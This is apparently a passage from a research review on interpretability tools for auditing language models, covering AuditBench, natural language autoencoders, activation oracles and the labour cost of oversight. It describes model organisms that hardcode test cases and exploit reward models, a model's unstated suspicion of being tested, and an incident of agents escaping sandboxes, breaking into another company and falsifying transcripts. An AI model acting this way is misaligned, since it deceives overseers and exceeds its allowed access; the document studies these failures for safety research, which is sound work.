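An autoencoder's raw output is far too long for an agent to use. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 questions, such as what it would reveal in debug mode, and took the 50 most active features for each token at one layer. If each prompt had 40 tokens, that would be 100,000 feature labels. The labels came from Goodfire, which had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama.

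Two filters then shortened the list. First, Claude Haiku 4.5, told to exclude a feature when in doubt, removed features about punctuation, code syntax, generic instructions and the like. It then scored how well the features at each token fitted a common theme, from 0 to 1, and the program dropped tokens that scored below 0.4. The researchers tested cutoffs on 12 of the models and chose the one that left the most useful evidence. Lower cutoffs let in noise, and higher ones removed too much.

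No person reads the features for each model, but the filters depend on people's judgement about which features matter, and that judgement may have been wrong for some behaviours. The coherence filter is instructed to reject features about an assistant's communication style, but flattery, self-promotion and growing enthusiasm are all matters of style. The filter could therefore have removed a feature that described one of them exactly before the agent received the list.

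The agent also couldn't choose which text to examine, because the tool always returned features from the same 50 prompts. The fastest win in the human auditing game had depended on that choice.

### Two behaviours with relevant features

One document model, which had supervised training against confession, expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when it discusses specific legislation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. Some of the features were about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

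The auditor did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The researchers had developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so the result may overstate how well all the tools work. The features clearly pointed to the right topic, but an auditor with the other tools wouldn't have needed them.

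Another model cheats on programming problems that have no solution. It hardcodes the test cases, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and presents this as a complete answer. One of its active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents that saw such features asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not identify the cheating.

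The two labels are about equally close to the behaviours they hint at, but the one about programming is harder to follow up. Asking a model what it thinks of AI regulation is an obvious next step, and the answer reveals the bias. A question about programming reveals nothing unless the problem is impossible and comes with tests, and the agent would think to set such a problem only if it already suspected cheating.

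### Why useful evidence didn't lead to answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a model received a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would help an auditor find it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Some gap is unavoidable in the second test, because the judge could approve evidence that only pointed to the right subject. For example, it might approve the programming label, although nothing in that label indicates cheating.

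The researchers give three causes. Agents underused good tools, never calling plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document models. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the model would have said anyway.

Noisy tools also drew agents away from methods that were working. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about topics raised in the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. The researchers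 computed the steering direction from a pair of replies, an honest one that admits to a harmful purpose and a dishonest one that denies it, so the direction may have represented confession as much as honesty.

The third cause is that agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis, as with the programming features. They also failed when the evidence was in plain English. The Petri summaries for one model described its enthusiasm rising over a conversation, which was the hidden behaviour, but agents interpreted this as sycophancy.

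Of the four reading tasks, the labels already existed and the filters had done some of the grouping. The agents failed at proposing what the model was doing and at judging whether a confession or a suspicious feature meant anything. More accurate labels would help little with the programming model, whose label was already accurate. The agent lacked an idea of how a model might misbehave in that setting, which a software tester might have without knowing anything about autoencoders.

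### Readable traces of narrow training

It is odd that a question about debug mode should activate features about AI regulation at all. A likely explanation is that training on one narrow subject leaves a trace of it in everything the model processes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this by comparing models before and after such training. They ran both versions on $N$ = 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

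$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j} \right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $n$. The texts are unrelated to the training, so differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel, leaving what the training added everywhere. The researchers translated this average into words and also used it to steer the model. One model had trained only on number sequences that passed on a preference for cats, and its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

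A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could question the model five times identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent without these results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Agents can therefore use white-box evidence well when it is short and clearly indicates the answer. AuditBench's autoencoder tool didn't subtract the original model's activations, although a developer would usually have both the original and the trained model. The benchmark thus left out a white-box method with a strong record on models of this kind.

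That record may not extend to ordinary models. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, since every training example shares a theme and the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme. Adding ordinary text to the training data mostly removed the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core topic. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

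This could explain part of the AuditBench results. White-box tools barely helped on the transcript models, whose training data included an equal amount of ordinary chat. They did help on the document models, which learned from descriptions of the behaviour, at least when those models had supervised training against confession. But the tools failed on the document models that had KTO instead, even though those models had learned from the same documents, so the traces can't be the whole explanation.

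### How realistic the test models are

The training method affects how easily white-box tools can detect a model's habit, even when models behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to give small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the habits appeared about equally often. Ease of detection still varied widely. Habits were often hardest to detect when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. Autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

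But artificial training doesn't always make a model easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these small models in *How to train your model organism* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The damage from crude training can obscure a habit as well as expose it, so white-box tools could do better or worse on a real model than on AuditBench.

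The benchmark's models have had unintended flaws. Because of an error in the KTO data, the first versions learned to add an invented user reply after their own, which affected about a fifth of the audits the researchers checked. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The new models still sometimes make up facts, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters. An auditor who correctly reported this would earn no credit.

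The researchers also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 of these with the original Qwen. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original did. The main results use the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama, but anyone who tests tools on the Qwen versions should first check that each model shows its intended behaviour.

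The scoring is generous as well. A run counts as a success if one guess in ten is right, so someone acting on the agent's report might have to rule out nine false leads. As in the hidden-objective game, none of the models is harmless, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would falsely accuse a harmless one. False accusations were the most common mistake in the sandbagging game.

### Whether a stronger agent would close the gap

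Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with a stronger agent. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) tested a new tool on the benchmark but kept the standard agent. A stronger agent would probably also do better with chat alone, so its overall score could rise without the interpretability tools becoming any more useful.

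The closest evidence comes from the study by Karvonen and colleagues, which used stronger agents on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The agents read the original conversation and predicted whether a change like this would alter the behaviour. They could look up autoencoder features five times, with each lookup returning 15 labels per token for up to 32 tokens, or at most 2,400 labels in total.

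The features didn't improve the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither did two other tools for reading activations. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The agents used the tools' output, which sometimes corrected a prediction and sometimes spoiled one. The output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

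This suggests that a more capable agent is not enough when a tool only lists what is active. But the task puts the tools at a disadvantage compared with an audit. The agents already knew which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor starts with nothing, so even a vague hint about the topic can be valuable. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open-ended task, closer to an audit, of finding unexpected differences between two models. A language model that described the differences did about as well as a method based on autoencoders, and its descriptions were usually more abstract.

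Anthropic uses tools of this kind to assess its own models before release, for example to support a claim that a model saw an unauthorised action as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained, which is a causal claim. They consider the tools valuable but advise treating causal claims based on them as suggestive until an experiment on the prompt or the activations confirms those claims.

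## Tools that answer in plain language

In those experiments, the agents that looked up autoencoder features received lists of active concepts and had to work out how they were connected. Another approach is to train a language model to describe an activation in sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advance on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose outputs are "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Non-experts can read these descriptions, but checking whether they are true is harder.

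### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), like a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds an activation from a description of it, but the description is English text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

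The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one word's numerical representation in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt version, the error is

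$$L = \|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

Both copies learn from this error. Ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output closer to $h$. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because the error can't be traced back through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to the smallest errors more likely.

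To measure progress, the researchers compare the NLA's average error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the NLA captures 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 70 percent, of the variation. The three Claude NLAs captured 60 to 80 percent.

### Why good rebuilding doesn't make the text readable or true

The verbaliser can reduce the reconstruction error without writing in English. In some early experiments, its text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. To write the summaries, Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. It had no access to activations, so the NLA's style, and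 perhaps some of its assumptions, come from those guesses.

The two copies could still have developed a private code hidden in readable sentences. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The verbaliser's text can still be false. Suppose it mentions a particular king whenever a passage is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that the name signals Korean history and rebuild the activation well, even if the passage never mentions the king. The main objection of Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

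Experiments support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of an NLA that started from implausible text. Training on reconstruction did not correct the bad start. A judge model rated only 0.7 percent of the NLA's final claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for a normal NLA. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims with false ones, which often left the reconstruction unchanged. In one public NLA, the reconstruction depended on as few as 2 percent of the specific claims.

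### Invented details

The descriptions contain information about the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user trait that can be inferred from the conversation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that NLAs are needed.

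*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions brought out knowledge that it couldn't otherwise report. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model might learn more by having it read the text.

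The same descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model answered questions about the source text using only the description, and another compared each claim in the description with the source.

| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
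|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates how often the NLAs are wrong about the model, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write can count as an error if the text so far doesn't support it. But many of the errors are claims the NLA made up. For a passage that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves produced a description with three wrong names.

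Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's general theme were more often true than its claims about names or quotations. Claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the text. Overseers care about claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check in the same way.

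More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the writing got worse. In Lek and colleagues' own training runs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which a judge model rewarded true statements about the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

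### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

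In another case, the correct answer to a calculation was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more often than it said so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run it did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

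To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript. A grader model flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
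| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, Opus 4.6 never stated any suspicion. The 4 percent for internal sessions comes from two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Besides comparing tests with ordinary use, the researchers ran two more checks. They first steered the model towards or away from the direction that represents being tested, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The share fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

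The percentages themselves mean little, because if the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 per transcript would flag about 5 percent of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's words did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long.

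Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA detected a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but they do not accept that this shows the model believes it is being tested. A representation of artificial wording or exam-style formatting would also have passed all three checks. A student can notice that a question is worded like a textbook exercise without wondering who is watching. The distinction matters for oversight because only a model that suspects it is being tested, and acts on that suspicion, would behave differently after release.

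Anthropic has continued to use NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that wasn't mentioned in the prompt or the reply.

### Agents and the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents investigating the Claude 3.5 Haiku model that exploits mistakes in reward models. The human teams had won by searching the model's training data, but some of the agents had no access to it. Among these, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of runs, while agents with other tools found it in under 3 percent. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

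Access to all the training data raised the agents' success rate, and the NLA raised it further. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, whether or not the agents had the data. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about reward models' mistakes, searching worked well by itself and the NLA was, if anything, a distraction.

The success without training data is encouraging, since real training data may not explain a model's flaws. But the researchers had help from earlier expert work, because they trained the NLA on a layer where previous research had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the reward models behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The results also aren't comparable with those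 of Anthropic's earlier agents, because the researchers changed the scoring rules to let agents win with evidence from the model's internals.

### What NLAs cost to run

Most of the training for Gemma 3 27B's NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Such transcripts are common in audits, so a person or a program has to choose which tokens to describe.

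Reusing an NLA on related models saves some training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA still works on lightly retrained versions of its model, and that quality clearly dropped only for the largest of the four models they tried. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

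Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for detecting passages in which a model had made up a fact, because the signs were spread across the passage. It was less suited to detecting secret words, and worked badly there, because they showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

### Asking an activation a question

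An NLA describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle answers a specific question instead. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were about the words just before or after the activation. Training took 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

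The main tests used models with hidden knowledge or harmful training. On Gemma models with a secret word, the oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. The oracle matched or beat every other method, white-box or black-box, on three of the four tasks. Oracles were later among the stronger white-box tools on AuditBench.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simpler recipe, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against the effect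 of word order by asking whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment" and then asking again with the two words swapped.

A "no" from an oracle is weak evidence too. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), retrained oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts present in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reduced invented and vague answers by using better training conversations and activations from several layers. It also points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, so a correct answer is hard to interpret.

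### Answers that can be traced to concepts

A predictive concept decoder also answers questions, but it records what each answer is based on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without access to the question. A decoder, which is a modified copy of Llama, receives the question and those concepts but not the activation. The researchers first trained the two together to predict the next words of web text, then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumed about its users.

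One test used a jailbreak that hides a dangerous request inside a dream. The decoder identified what Llama was about to do in half the cases. Questioning Llama directly worked less than 30 percent of the time, as did a similar tool without the concept list. On another jailbreak, the decoder did more than three times as well when it could read the activations directly, so the short concept list can leave out important information.

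The list is most useful when an answer is surprising. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually to protect the user, but the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too, which weakens this evidence.

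A second case is more convincing. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder and its concepts both linked this error to dates. Other researchers had already shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects it.

### Reading out single words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, needs no second language model. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, it lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ affects the final layer's activation $y_s$ at that token and every later token $s$, and averaged the result over tokens and a thousand prompts:

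$$J = \underset{\text{prompts},\, s \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J$ and applying the model's normal last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging across contexts removes effects that depend on one context. For example, a change that raises the score for "fake" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts has an average effect of 3, while a change that raises it by 9 in one context and lowers it by 4 and 5 in the others has an average effect of zero.

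In safety tests, the resulting lists included "leverage" and "panic" when the model's reply did not. They also included "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. Removing the representations behind those words sometimes made the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This experiment goes further than the three checks on the NLA because it measures how the apparent suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

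The lens only ranks words, so it can't give a false explanation, but readers have to work out the explanation themselves. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards much of the noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, predicts that the lens will be a useful but limited source of hypotheses in audits.

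### Who knows when to doubt a sentence

These tools remove most of the work of labelling and grouping, but they make it harder to see how reliable the result is. An attribution graph shows error nodes where the method failed, and a reader can follow its arrows and test each step. An NLA's description doesn't mark errors, so a false sentence looks just like a true one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The verbaliser could also make its own inferences, which would then appear in the description as the model's.

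Expert users allow for this. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes instead of trusting individual claims, and looks for independent evidence before fully relying on a finding. An official who has read only that the tool reveals an AI's thoughts would have no reason to be so careful. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a troubling one as proof that a model is safe.

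Readers can test a tool's description without knowing how the tool produced it. One test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA description at the newline before the second line was about a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This resembles the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas graph, but it is less precise. Inserting the reconstructed activation directly had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had found the planning.

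A second edit avoided putting the answer into the text. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and it gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the activation made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction. It would then show that the activation matters, but not that the description was right. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

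The other test is whether a description helps to predict what the model will do, and the results are poor. In the experiments with changed prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLA descriptions stated the cause of a behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and improvements that helped on other tests didn't help on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

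Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the NLA contributed to its published successes. They described four of the behaviours, including the replies in Russian and the ignored tool result, to older Claude models and asked for possible causes. The models' first three guesses included the cause reported in the NLA study at least 60 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models, but the result suggests that choosing between explanations is harder than thinking of them.

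Some of that choosing needs no expertise. In the conversation that ended in Russian, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the word was not the cause. Anyone who can edit a prompt could do this, and an agent can run a full set of these experiments for one or two dollars. But the method works only when someone can change the suspected cause without changing anything else. A model's suspicion that it is being tested usually can't be changed on its own, because almost any change that makes a test more convincing also changes the task.

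## What the need for trained readers means for oversight

If only trained people can read a model's internals, such reading may never do much for oversight. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight has to grow as people use AI more.
2. Reading a model's internals takes trained people.
3. The number of trained people grows slowly.
4. Therefore, reading internals cannot carry oversight.

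This argument seems right about experts who study attribution graphs one at a time, but it is less convincing about other uses of a model's internals because each of its premises is only partly true.

### How much reading there would be

A monitor that blocks dangerous actions has to examine every action, so its work doubles when the number of AI agents doubles. An audit before release takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a billion will use the model. The total work of auditing grows with the number of models and how often developers update them. The work of labelling a dictionary of features also grows with the number of models, but the work of reading attribution graphs grows with the number of prompts.

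Experts could not keep up with the work each prompt requires. If 500 experts each spent 1,500 hours a year on graphs, at one to two hours per graph, they would finish between 375,000 and 750,000 graphs a year. But each graph explains the choice of only one token, so a reply of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, and the experts could fully explain only 750 to 1,500 such replies a year. In practice, they would study a few tokens in a few replies, and they would need some other method for choosing them.

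The number of trained people is small but has grown quickly. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that means from 10 to 300, the number nearly doubled every year. But not all of these researchers read features or graphs, and the next few hundred may not either. According to Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

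Only some tasks need trained people to read features and graphs. Programs already label and group features cheaply, so the cost of using them at scale is a fair test of the premise that oversight needs trained readers.

### What the work costs

The table applies per-item figures from earlier studies to 1,000 attribution graphs and to a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied. Nobody seems to have timed people labelling features, so the hours for that task are based on an assumed one to ten minutes per feature.

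| Task | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate 1,000 graphs | 1,000 to 2,000 hours | $50 (small graphs) to $600 (dense graphs) |
| Label 16,384 features | 270 to 2,700 hours | $210 with Delphi, or $6,400 to $27,900 with an agent |

If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, annotating the graphs by hand costs $100,000 to $200,000, at least 160 times as much as doing it by machine. The agent can label one dictionary at an affordable cost, but that dictionary covers only one layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and labelling a dictionary of this size for each would cost about $170,000 to $720,000. Larger models have more layers and usually need larger dictionaries.

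These sums leave out the cost of training the dictionaries and the time experts spent writing the programs' rules. They also assume that every graph is worth annotating, although Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of their prompts.

The biggest omission is the cost of checking the machine's explanations. Suppose an expert checks one graph in 20 and spends two hours on each. For 1,000 graphs, that takes 100 hours and costs $10,000, which is 17 to 200 times as much as the annotation itself. Machine annotation therefore makes reading cheap only if nobody checks much of it, or if the checking is also automatic.

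### Keeping experts for investigations

Experts may not need to read most of the output. Cheap methods could screen every transcript, leaving experts to investigate the few that matter.

The expert time needed depends heavily on how often the screening raises a false alarm. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million show dangerous behaviour, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. At an hour per transcript, experts would spend about 10,000 hours reviewing false alarms to confirm 90 real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the whole review would take about 190 hours. A language model could review the alarms first, but it would probably dismiss some of the real cases.

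Experts also need evidence to examine. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

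METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. Henry concludes that the model only looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That goes a little far, since reading it might have revealed nothing useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that most current techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complex environments, and this incident involved both. Still, if experts are to investigate, developers must at least keep the model and the means to run it.

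The screening failed because OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI's report on the breach states that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### When the reader is also a model

Another way around the shortage of experts is to automate the reading entirely. The automatic reader is a language model, though, and someone has to catch its mistakes. A second model could do this, but someone would then have to check that model too.

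Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain false details. Both halves of the autoencoder also start as copies of the model under study, so if that model had learned to mislead its overseers, a reader made from it might do the same.

Using several readers helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose two readers each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of these cases get past both. If half of each reader's misses are cases neither can recognise, and the rest are independent, about 5.3 percent get past both, and adding readers with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 5 percent. Models from different developers might share fewer blind spots, but they often learn from similar text.

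### Checking a claim instead of finding it

The best response to this regress is that checking a causal claim can be much easier than finding it. An automatic reader might search thousands of features before identifying one as the cause of an answer. A program can then test that claim by suppressing the feature and checking whether the answer changes, without relying on the reader.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's collection of preliminary results. When asked for the colour of grass, the model activated two features that both seemed to mean "green", with nearly indistinguishable example texts and promoted words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

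They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
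| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Example texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given the usual evidence for a label, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than guessing. Suppressing each of the three to five features in turn gives the answer directly. Ten groups are a small sample, but the result suggests that an experiment that takes little compute can answer a question that a capable reader cannot answer from descriptions.

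A feature that fails one test may still matter in another setting. The "green" feature that had no effect on the question about grass turned out to concern the codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue. An automatic check that used only the first question would have missed this effect.

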